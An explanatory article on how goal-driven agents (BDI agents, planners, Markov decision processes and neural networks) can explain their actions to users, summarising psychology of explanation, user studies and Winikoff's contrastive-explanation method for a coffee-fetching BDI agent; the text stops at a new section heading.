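# How goal-driven agents explain themselves to users: belief-desire-intention agents, planners, Markov decision processes and neural networks

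## Goal-driven agents and what it takes to explain one

A goal-driven agent is a program or robot that chooses actions over time to reach goals or collect reward. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and programs that play video games. People who use these agents, or who share a building or road with them, sometimes want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to answer them. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which could list the rules behind a conclusion. Interest then declined, but it returned in the 2010s along with neural networks whose workings even their makers could not interpret directly.

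Much of the revived interest went to classifiers, programs that label an input. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. This answer relies only on the picture and the meanings of the two labels.

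Actions are harder to explain. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that carries out an exploration task and then takes part in a debriefing. Its supervisor wants to know which alternatives it considered, which actions it executed and why, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. The robot's camera image at any one moment contains little of this information. The robot may have turned left because of an order it received an hour earlier, or because of something that would have happened later if it had turned right. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that training by reward pushes an agent towards a high total over a whole episode, not the best immediate result. There is also no list of correct actions to compare its choices with, like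 the list of correct labels used for a classifier. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) names two difficulties on the user's side: people cannot search through as many possibilities as a program can, and they may have a different mental model of the agent, its task and its world.

### One robot, five ways of deciding

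Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office. The short corridor takes two minutes and the long one takes four. Sometimes a cleaning cart blocks the short corridor beyond a bend, and the robot has to back out and take the long one, which brings the trip to eight minutes. One morning the robot takes the long corridor, and somebody in the office asks why. The answers the robot can truthfully give depend on the program that controls it.

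The program may be a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which is programmed with explicit beliefs, goals (desires) and plans it has committed to (intentions). The design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that commitment distinguishes an intention from a desire. A programmer writes a library of plans in advance and specifies the conditions under which each applies. In each cycle, the agent finds the plans that fit its current events and beliefs, selects one, adds it to its intentions and executes a step. It then takes in new events, drops whatever has failed or become impossible, and starts again. The parcel robot has two delivery plans, and the one for the short corridor applies only if no cart is there. One of its stored beliefs is that a cart is there, so it selects the other plan.

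The robot can therefore answer with its goal of getting the parcel to the office and its belief that a cart was in the short corridor. Both are stored in memory as symbols, and both contributed to the choice. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021, preprint), describes the usual procedure. The agent keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals that belong in the explanation. For example, it can explain that a simulated boy opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Selection is the hard part, because not every entry in the log helps the listener, and larger agents arrange their goals and subgoals in a goal-plan tree with many possible reasons for each action. The standard cycle also has no lookahead, so the parcel robot never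 worked out how long the short corridor would have taken and cannot include that in its explanation.

A planner does work such things out. It is a program that searches a model of actions, an initial state and a goal for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards; usually it also has a cost. Chakraborti and colleagues write the model as a transition function

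$$\delta : A \times S \to S \times \mathbb{R},$$

which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the cost of getting there. A plan is a sequence $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost $c(\pi)$ is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest cost.

Suppose the short corridor now has a fire door. Driving through has the precondition that the door is open, and calling a porter to open it takes three minutes. The plan "call the porter, take the short corridor" then takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes, against 4 for the long corridor, so the robot can explain that it took the long corridor because it was faster. If no porter is on duty, the short route is impossible, and the robot can answer that the long corridor was the only plan that reached the goal. Both answers are correct within the robot's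 model, but a colleague who knows that the door is already propped open will accept neither.

Costs and effects are certain in this kind of planning. A Markov decision process (MDP) brings in chance. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, R, p \rangle$: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state. Most authors add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A solution cannot be a fixed sequence of actions, because nobody knows in advance which states will come up. It is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. Two functions evaluate a policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect when starting in state $s$ and following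 $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total to expect when taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Suppose the parcel robot loses one point per minute, without discounting, and a cart rolls into the short corridor on half of all trips, after the robot has set off. The short corridor then has an expected value of ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−8) = −5. The robot took the long corridor because its expected value, −4, is higher. Answering that the short corridor was blocked would be false, because on half of such mornings it stays clear and the robot would have arrived sooner by taking it.

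Many agents learn these values by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In a common method, Q-learning, the agent takes an action, receives reward $r$, lands in state $s'$ and corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

The agent ends up with the −4 and the −5 but no record of carts. It can report which corridor has the higher value, but someone has to recover the factors that produced those values to explain why.

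An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the true state is hidden and the agent acts on probabilities it computes from observations. These probabilities, one for each possible state, make up the agent's belief state, whereas a belief in a BDI agent is a stored statement. Suppose that, before the robot sets off, the cart is either already behind the bend or not. The robot has heard wheels and calculates a 0.7 probability that the cart is there, using a method explained in a later section. The short corridor is then worth 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−8) = −6.2 and the long one is still worth −4, so the robot takes the long corridor and can cite a 70 percent chance that the short one is blocked. It would make the same choice at 40 percent, because the long corridor is better whenever the probability exceeds one third. A listener who is told "40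 percent" but not the one-third threshold may well find the detour absurd.

The last robot runs on a neural network that maps observations to actions. The camera image enters as a grid of numbers, layers of learned weights turn it into a number for each available action, and the robot takes the action with the highest number. The MDP still describes the task, and the network is one way to represent a policy or a value function when there are far too many states for a table. Saulières cites the Deep Q-Network, which approximates $Q$ in this way. Nothing inside the network is labelled "goal" or "cart", but researchers can compute which parts of the image influenced the output most and colour them in. The office worker then gets a picture with a yellow sign highlighted at the mouth of the short corridor. The picture doesn't show whether training tied the sign to carts, to wet floors or just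 to turning left.

### What people expect from an answer

For all five robots, "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains why planets are round, without any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. The coloured image explains "how come?", and a goal explains "what for?".

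When people explain what others do, they mostly answer the question "what for?". In *F.EX*, a manual for classifying everyday explanations by the psychologist Bertram Malle (2000), the first step is to decide whether the speaker regards the behaviour as intentional. If not, the speaker gives a cause, such as that Anne yawned in the lecture because she had slept too little. For an intentional action, people can give a reason, which is something the agent had in mind when deciding. Malle sorts reasons into desires, beliefs and valuings. A desire can be fulfilled, as when Anne waters her plants because she wants them to grow. A belief can be true or false, as when she applauds because she thought the performance was excellent. A valuing is a liking or preference, such as enjoying skiing, and can be neither fulfilled nor true. According to Knobe and Malle, people explain intentional behaviour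 by such reasons more often than by anything else.

Malle's manual gives two rules for distinguishing reasons from other things that led to an action. The agent must have been at least dimly aware of the reason and must have regarded it as suitable grounds for acting. "He gave in because he is good-natured" does not give a reason, since he was hardly thinking about his own good nature. Malle counts it as causal history, which lies behind the reasons but is not itself a reason. A later chapter, *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005), lists what people look for before they call an action intentional: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action leads to it, an intention to act, the skill to do so, and awareness of fulfilling the intention while acting.

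The BDI robot comes close to this by design. Its goal and belief were inputs to the choice, much as a person's reasons are, though a valuing needs something extra, such as a stored ranking of options. The neural network fits poorly because, although the yellow sign affected its output, nothing in the program corresponds to treating the sign as a reason to take a detour. In Malle's terms, the sign is closer to a cause, like the sunshine that puts Anne in a good mood without her noticing.

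People refer to mental states as often when explaining the behaviour of self-driving cars as when explaining that of human drivers, according to *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025). The study showed 54 people short traffic scenes, 14 in all, and asked them to explain in their own words what one of the vehicles did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. They judged explanations by purpose ("in order to") significantly better than counterfactual ones ("if x had been different"), and how purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found it. Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals over plain causes, but with very simple systems, such as a program that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. People may see a car in traffic as an agent but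 such a program as a rule. Because people wrote all the explanations, the study shows designers what sort of explanation users like to hear, but not whether a given car contains anything that would make the explanation true.

Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology because he thought his colleagues were relying on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation. He draws four findings from them. First, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Second, they are selective. Nobody expects the complete cause of an event, and people pick one or two causes, with some bias, out of very many. Third, they are social, part of a conversation in which the explainer takes into account what the listener seems to believe already. Fourth, "probabilities probably don't matter",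 by which Miller means that citing a probability works less well than citing a cause, and that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless its own cause is also given.

This suggests giving an office worker who asked about the detour an answer like "a cart usually stands there on Mondays" rather than "70 percent". The advice is awkward for an MDP or a POMDP, because those programs compute expected values and probabilities. Miller also drew it from research on how people explain things to one another and did not test it on users of agents.

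Contrast has been the easiest of the findings to implement in a program. In a contrastive question, "why X rather than Y?", the alternative Y is the foil. Chakraborti and colleagues define the foil of a plan $\pi$ as another plan $\pi'$, which the user may state in full, in part or not at all. "Why didn't you use the short corridor?" gives a partial foil, which stands for every plan that includes the short corridor. They count an explanation as successful if it enables the user to verify that the planner would not have produced $\pi'$, or that $\pi'$ is no better than $\pi$. This standard is stricter than user satisfaction, and stricter than what most experiments on people measure.

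### What studies measure

Studies of explanations report success in at least six senses, and a good result in one of them says little about the others.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Participants rate explanations or choose between them | Whether the explanation is true or of any use |
| Trust | Participants rate how far they would rely on the agent, or researchers watch whether they do | Whether the agent deserves it |
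| Self-rated understanding | Participants say how well they understand the agent | Whether they do |
| Prediction | Participants forecast the agent's next action or identify its goal | Whether they can act on what they know |
| Task performance | Researchers score a job that participants do with the agent | Which part of the explanation helped |
| Faithfulness | Researchers compare the explanation with what in fact produced the behaviour | Whether anybody understands it |

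Unlike the rest, faithfulness can be tested without participants. For a BDI agent, this is largely a matter of reading the log correctly. For a network, it takes experiments, such as editing the sign out of the camera image to see whether the robot still turns away. For language models, which produce fluent reasons on request, it is a research problem of its own. Gyevnar and colleagues complain that much research covers only faithfulness and not what listeners make of the explanation. Explanations can just as easily fail the other way, by satisfying a listener without being faithful. "A cart was in the way" would please the office worker whichever program was running, but it would be wrong for the MDP robot.

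Towers and colleagues show that self-rated understanding can differ greatly from actual understanding. They trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants then saw game positions, each with an explanation of what an agent was doing, and had to identify the agent's goal. They were right 53.0 percent of the time with a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training, 34.9 percent with a description of the rewards it expected over its next 40 steps, 28.7 percent with a sentence naming its next action, and 22.5 percent with a heat map of the influential parts of the screen. Random guessing would give 25 percent. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

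Most of the above-chance accuracy with expected rewards came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so it could be identified by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals stayed near chance.

Participants did not notice how badly they were doing. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and of how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four types. With the sentence about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. The study covered one game and one method of each type, which is too little evidence to rank videos above heat maps in general. But it does show that a questionnaire about understanding cannot replace a test of it. Sado and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hase and Bansal, that the explanations users considered good were not the ones that helped them predict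 what a program would do.

### What the reviews found

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic review of explanations by goal-driven agents. It covered 62 papers, selected from 303 published between 2008 and 2018. BDI was the most common named design, with nine papers, while MDPs, POMDPs and neural networks had three each. Another 22 papers did not state how they generated explanations, and 18 used a method devised for that paper. Thirty-nine of the 62 drew on no theory of how people explain things. User studies appeared in 59 percent of the papers, 9 percent had only a computational evaluation, and 32 percent had no evaluation. Testing on people was therefore more common than the field's reputation suggests, but it mostly used simple scenarios. Only 16 percent of the papers adapted the explanation to the person receiving it, which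 is hard to reconcile with Miller's view of explanation as a conversation.

The 2023 review by Sado and colleagues covers papers from 2016 to 2020 and sorts them by how the agent behaves. Deliberative agents, such as BDI agents and planners, keep a symbolic model of the world and reason over it. Reactive agents respond to each situation without such a model, and the review classes most agents trained by deep reinforcement learning as reactive. Hybrid agents combine the two. The division is useful because a deliberative agent can report on its own reasoning, while a reactive one usually needs a second program to interpret it. Like the earlier review, this one found far more work on explaining classifiers than on explaining agents with goals.

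Saulières gives a more recent count, covering papers up to 2024, but only for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Of 238 works that propose or use a method of explanation, 55 (23 percent) ran a user study. The difference from the 59 percent of 2019 does not necessarily show a decline, because the two reviews counted different things. Anjomshoae and colleagues included only agents that communicate an explanation to somebody, and researchers who build such agents are more likely to test them on people. Saulières also includes methods that only make a policy easier to inspect. It is safer to conclude that user tests are least common for the agents that are hardest to understand.

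Saulières also counts works by what they explain, listing 176 on an agent's policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. He guesses that this imbalance comes from the influence of research on classifiers, where researchers explain either one decision or the entire model.

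## A coffee-fetching agent that answers from its beliefs, goals and preferences

Since 2018, Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, and several colleagues have studied how a BDI agent can select which reasons to include in an explanation, mostly using one example. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) describes Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. A small kitchen has a free machine that needs a staff card and makes bad coffee. Jo's colleague Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, which is also free but available only when Ann is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. Jo stands in for a BDI agent, and the example is used to study how such an agent should answer when someone asks why it went where it did.

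### The goal-plan tree

The agent's options form a goal-plan tree, with the goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches:

```
get coffee (choose one)
├── kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in sequence)
│   ├── get a staff card (choose one)
│   │   ├── get own card, if Jo has one
│   │   └── get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
│   ├── go to the kitchen
│   └── get coffee from the kitchen machine
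├── office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in sequence)
│   ├── go to the office
│   ├── get a pod
│   └── get coffee from Ann's machine
└── shop coffee, if Jo has money (in sequence)
    ├── go to the shop
    ├── pay
    └── get coffee from the shop
```

The agent works through the tree from the top. It carries out sequences of steps in order, and when a goal offers a choice, it takes an option whose condition it believes is true. As in a planner's model, actions have preconditions and effects, though the effects are called postconditions here. For example, being at the shop is the postcondition of walking there and a precondition of getting coffee there.

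*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of choice because they need different explanations. At a *one* node, several options may be open and the agent picks one, as in the coffee tree. At a *sone* node, the agent checks the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds, without comparing the open options. At an *xone* node, the conditions exclude each other, so if the chosen option's condition holds, the others must fail. Goals without a choice are either *seq*, with their steps in a fixed order, or *all*, with their steps in any order.

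So far the tree contains goals and beliefs but no valuings, the preferences that Malle counts as a third type of reason. Winikoff and colleagues add them by giving each way of getting coffee three attributes: quality, cost and distance. The kitchen's coffee is bad and free, Ann's is good and free, and the shop's is very good and expensive. Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance. Whether he prefers the shop to Ann's office can still depend on how much money he has and where he starts.

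The attributes go back to an earlier design, in which preferences actually decide what the agent does. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You* (2017), describe a robot that chooses an elderly person's dinner. Every plan has numbers for its effect on values such as health, wealth and the user's desires: ordering pizza adds 20 to desire but eating it takes 5 from health, while a frozen dinner adds 10 to health. How much a value $v$ counts at a given moment depends on how well the robot has served it lately:

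$$CI(v) = sal(v,g) \times f\bigl(T(v) - S(v)\bigr).$$

Here $T(v)$ is a target level for the value, $S(v)$ is its current level, and $sal(v,g)$ is its importance for the goal $g$. The programmer chooses the function $f$, which can ignore small shortfalls. If the user's wealth is well above its target, the price of dinner hardly matters, even when wealth is important for that goal. The robot then selects plans by a weighted sum. When such a robot cites a preference, that preference contributed to the decision.

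### How the agent collects its reasons

The explanation function takes three inputs: the action somebody asks about, the tree, and the trace, which is the record of what the agent did. If the action is not in the trace, the only correct answer is that the agent did not do it. Otherwise, the function collects reasons from several places.

The function starts with the goals above the action. In the tree, "shop coffee" is above "pay", and "get coffee" is above "shop coffee". The function keeps "shop coffee" and skips "get coffee", because saying that the agent wanted coffee from the shop is more informative than saying that it wanted coffee. For the same reason, the function skips every goal that offers a choice.

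The next reasons are the beliefs that made the action possible, which are the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, along with the conditions on the options the agent took to reach that action. For example, Jo could go to the shop because he had money. The 2026 version leaves out a precondition if an earlier step in the sequence was certain to make it true. It therefore does not give being at the shop as a reason for getting coffee there, because the agent had just walked there for that purpose.

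The remaining beliefs and the valuings explain why the agent chose this option and not another. Suppose the agent chose option $N_x$, whose condition is $C_x$, and could in principle have chosen any other option $N_i$ with condition $C_i$. At a *one* node, the choice contributes these reasons:

$$\{B: C_x\} \;\cup\; \{B: \neg C_i \mid C_i \text{ was false}\} \;\cup\; \{V: N_i < N_x \mid C_i \text{ was true}\}.$$

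$B$ marks a belief and $V$ a valuing, and $N_i < N_x$ means that the agent preferred $N_x$. Each rejected option was either ruled out, which is explained by a belief, or open but less attractive, which is explained by a valuing. Suppose Jo goes to the shop while Ann is out and a staff card is available. His reasons are that he had money, that Ann was not in her office, and that he preferred the shop to the kitchen. If Ann had been in, Jo would not cite her absence but would say that he preferred the shop to both the kitchen and her office.

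The function infers this preference from the choice rather than looking it up in memory. The agent could have gone to the kitchen but went to the shop, so the function concludes that it preferred the shop. The inference is sound for an agent that compares its options, like the robot that picks dinner. An agent that chose at random among its available options would give the same answer, but it would be false.

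The 2021 version adds two types of reason. One is the preparatory link, which explains an action by naming a later action that depends on it. For example, Jo went to the kitchen because he had to be there to get coffee. The link applies only when the later action needs the earlier one's postcondition and can only happen after it.

The other type is a failed attempt. Suppose Jo chooses Ann's office while she is in, but she leaves for a meeting before he arrives. He cannot get a pod, and because that step belongs to a sequence, the whole plan for office coffee fails. The failure moves up the tree until it reaches a goal with another option, and Jo goes to the shop. If asked why, he answers that he had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and tried to get pod coffee but failed. The function excludes the failed branch when it collects other reasons, so the attempt appears only once.

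A second algorithm turns the reasons into English and names the attributes behind a preference. If quality matters most, the agent can say that the shop has the best coffee. If it went to the kitchen even though the shop's coffee is better, it can say that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. Collecting the reasons is fast enough to be practical because the time it takes is proportional to the size of the tree.

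### Why its own card, and why not a colleague's?

The list of reasons gets longer as the tree gets larger. In Winikoff's 2026 example, an agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. Unlike Jo, this agent prefers the kitchen to the shop. It has six reasons to give when somebody asks "why did you get your own card?" Adding "instead of a colleague's" to the question narrows the list to two.

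| Reason | Where it comes from | When the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | Removed: the same goal stands above the foil |
| It had its own card | Precondition of the action and condition for choosing it | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Condition for choosing kitchen coffee | Removed: the foil depends on it too |
| Ann was not in her office | Option ruled out at "get coffee" | Removed: the foil also lies under kitchen coffee |
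| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Open option at "get a staff card" | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Open option at "get coffee" | Removed: the foil also lies under kitchen coffee |

Winikoff uses the foil as a filter. The filter removes goals and conditions that held if they are attached to a node above both the action and the foil, such as the wish for kitchen coffee and the availability of a staff card. It also removes options attached to these nodes that the agent ruled out or passed over, except at the lowest such node, where the action and the foil diverge. In the example this node is "get a staff card", so the preference between the two cards stays. Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop are removed because they belong to "get coffee", one choice higher up.

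The filter also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this rule on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on what speakers may assume of each other in conversation. Somebody who asks why the agent did X and not F implies that X was the first action that surprised them, so the agent doesn't need to explain the earlier steps. The rule removes nothing in the coffee example, because getting the card was the first action.

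People often don't state the foil, the alternative they are comparing the action with. Winikoff's solution is to work out every foil the speaker could have had in mind and keep a reason if it passes the filter for at least one of them. A foil is valid only if it and the actual action branch from the same choice and each could be the first step after it, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything it might have done.

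In the coffee tree, though, this solution does not shorten the answer when the user names no foil. Getting one's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The office and shop options branch off from the agent's actual course at the top of the tree, so there are no shared goals or conditions to filter out, and the agent answers "why did you get your own card?" with all six reasons. The filter can also keep too much when the user names a foil. Asked why it got its own card instead of going to the shop, the agent would still mention that Ann was out and that it preferred its own card to a colleague's, though neither reason has anything to do with the shop.

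To measure how much stating a foil usually shortens an answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five branches at each goal. These dimensions follow a 22-node tree that other researchers had written for a pancake-making robot. For every action and every valid foil, a program counted the reasons in the full and contrastive answers. As full answers grew beyond ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator and one for a logistics service. The reduction matters for larger agents, whose full answers can contain more than 20 reasons. But counting reasons does not show whether the shorter answer contains what the user wanted to know.

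### Which reasons people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues first put the coffee scenario to 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Three groups each read about a different choice by Jo and ranked five explanations of it. When Jo had gone to Ann's office, one explanation combined a valuing with a belief (this was the best coffee available and he had no money). Two contained only valuings, one vague (this was the best coffee available) and one specific (it was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's). The fourth contained only beliefs (he had no money and Ann was in). The fifth gave a goal and the belief that made it achievable (he wanted coffee and Ann was in), following one of the fixed rules Maaike Harbers had proposed for selecting reasons.

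The explanation that combined a valuing with a belief and the one that gave only the specific valuing did best. Two of the three groups placed the combination ahead of the specific valuing alone. The vague valuing came last except in the group where Jo had gone to the shop, where it was a reasonable explanation because the shop does have the best coffee.

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different scenario and added links as a type of reason. Participants, many of them students, were asked to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM had just bought them a bus ticket home on its own initiative. In the scenario they usually walk or cycle, so they press a button marked "please explain". The longest of the five explanations contained every type of reason. SAM believed that money was available but a bicycle was not (beliefs). The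 bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user (valuing). SAM needed a ticket so that the user could take the bus (link), and it wanted the user to be able to catch the bus (desire). The other four contained beliefs and the valuing, the valuing alone, beliefs alone, or beliefs and the desire.

The explanation that combined beliefs with the valuing ranked highest. The longest explanation and the valuing alone came next, with no significant difference between them, and the two explanations without a valuing came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated the effect of each ingredient with a model that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favourite of five, then the favourite of the remaining four, and so on. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that participants preferred an explanation by about eleven, an increase of 1,002 percent. Beliefs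 raised the odds by 127 percent and desires by 72 percent, but the difference was not significant. A link lowered the odds by 69 percent.

The figure for links is the least reliable, because only one explanation contained a link and it was also the longest. Participants may have disliked its length rather than the link. They did not rank an explanation with beliefs, a valuing and a desire but no link, which would have separated the two effects. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore advise against dropping links for now. They are more confident about length in general, because the favourite explanation was longer than two of the others. This counts against earlier systems that gave a single belief or a single goal.

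The result for valuings is more solid because it agrees with the coffee study and three of the five explanations contained one. Why people like valuings is less clear. SAM's valuing concerns what the user cares about, whereas Jo's concerns his own taste in coffee, so participants may have liked an assistant that considered their priorities rather than the mention of a preference itself. In both studies, people compared explanations of a single decision side by side, so the rankings show only what people choose from a list.

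### When a full explanation did worse than none

The 2026 experiment also measured trust and had a group that received no explanation, which neither of the earlier studies had. Winikoff recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and received 161 responses. Twelve people failed both attention-check questions, 18 failed one, and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust. Excluding all of them left 104 participants.

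Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and the third received none. After each situation, participants said whether the system had done what it should. At the end, participants in all three groups saw the full and contrastive versions of each explanation and chose between them.

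Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, though the drone's was only just so (p = 0.042). Participants given contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two of the three pancake situations. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ in any situation. Self-rated understanding differed in one of the six situations, which could easily be due to chance.

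Preferences varied between situations, and so did how the explanations compared with no explanation. The table shows these results alongside the number of reasons in each version, counted from the wording participants saw.

| What the system did | Reasons, full | Reasons, contrastive | Version participants preferred | Confidence that the system acted correctly, full compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
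| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive | No significant difference |
| Mixed the batter by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive | No significant difference |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full | Lower |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full | Lower |
| Handed supplies to a rescuer | 7 | 3 | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Flew towards the depot | 7 | 2 | No clear preference | No significant difference |

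Neither full nor contrastive explanations raised trust significantly above the level of the group that received none, although Winikoff had expected any explanation to increase trust and confidence. In two situations, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given no explanation. People given a contrastive explanation showed no such difference.

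Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust, which goes slightly beyond the results. Median trust was lower with a full explanation (between 3.0 and 3.17) than without an explanation (3.33 and 3.5), but the difference was not significant. The significant result, on confidence in the system's correctness, is also fragile. Its p values of 0.010 and 0.012 were corrected for comparing three groups but not for testing six situations, and a strict correction for the six would put both just above the usual limit of 0.05. It seems fair to treat this result as a warning that needs a second experiment.

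Winikoff suspects that an explanation lowers people's confidence when it is too long or too complex. The results don't support the part about length, since the two full explanations that lowered confidence had four reasons each, while the two with seven did no measurable harm. Kaptein and colleagues, who had found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, thought that people might be put off by hearing what they already knew. This fits the pancake robot, whose reasons for flipping the pancake included wanting to cook pancakes and wanting to make pancakes.

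The drone's explanation has a different problem. Participants had just read that the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer and that its battery was low. It then flew towards a charging station and gave as one of its reasons that it had received no new requests, which some readers may have taken as a sign that it had forgotten the rescuer. A description of the flight alone gives less cause for doubt, because people can supply a sensible reason themselves. No experiment has compared these possibilities.

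Participants preferred full explanations to contrastive ones in only two situations, which, oddly, were the same two in which full explanations lowered confidence. Winikoff attributes the preference in the pancake robot's case to the foil. In the contrastive version, the robot used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake because it had a spatula. The filter had removed the fact that the first side was done, which a person would need if they wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all. The same account works for the drone. In its contrastive version, the drone flew towards the station instead of charging at once because it was not there yet. Hardly anyone would have asked about that after reading about the rescuer, and only the full version mentioned the low battery.

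Winikoff therefore recommends that users state the foil themselves. This would also keep the agent from giving all six reasons in the coffee tree, as it does when the foil is unstated. A further recommendation is to test explanations on representative users before putting them into a product, since a poor explanation may do harm.

All six actions in the experiment were sensible, so more trust was a good outcome. It is unknown whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a robot that had made a mistake, a case that may matter more to users. Part of people's trust had little to do with explanations. People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust the pancake robot (a correlation of 0.52), the drone (0.38) and, in the earlier study, SAM (0.46).

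### What a programmer has to supply

The plans that a BDI programmer already writes by hand contain most of the goal-plan tree, but the explanation function needs more. The core syntax of AgentSpeak, a common language for BDI agents, does not include the preconditions and postconditions of actions, so somebody has to add them. Somebody also has to assign each option its attributes and rank them. If the programmer misjudges what the user cares about, SAM will justify a bus ticket by citing a preference for speed that the user does not have.

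Many existing agents have no preferences to report. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak. Jason tries plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first whose condition holds. The agent can report that the conditions of earlier plans failed, but it can give a valuing, the type of reason participants liked most, only if the programmer supplies preferences separately.

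*AgentSpeaX* also addresses a weakness of the original tree, which does not represent time. A cleaning robot may pick up rubbish many times, each time for a different reason, and its plans may call themselves repeatedly. The new version attaches a time to every belief, goal and plan in the log. If a user asks why the robot picked up rubbish at step 2, it can answer that there was rubbish at its location at step 2 and none at step 1. The team has so far tried this on a small example and converted the robot's log by hand.

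*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) does not need a separate tree. The program compares the plan that the agent followed with a plan that contains the foil, and looks for conditions that only the foil's plan required. It then searches the log for the event that made each condition fail. In their example, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would give the reason that no beer was available. *Ex-Plan* also reports when the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge, which helps a user who remembers putting some there. However, the user must always name a foil. If both plans were possible, the program also cannot always explain why the agent preferred one, which is what valuings are meant to explain. Davies and Esfandiari tested the program on three scripted scenarios, without participants.

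The evidence on how users are affected comes from Winikoff's three studies, all of which described an agent in writing. Participants did not experience the results of the agent's choices, such as drinking bad coffee or paying for a bus ticket, and in the 2026 experiment a person had translated the program's output into English. Someone who uses an agent every day would know more about how it usually behaves and might ask about other things. Participants gave ratings and rankings and reported their trust, but none of the studies had them predict what the agent would do next or work with it on a task.

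## A firefighting trainer and a kitchen robot: which reasons to give, and when

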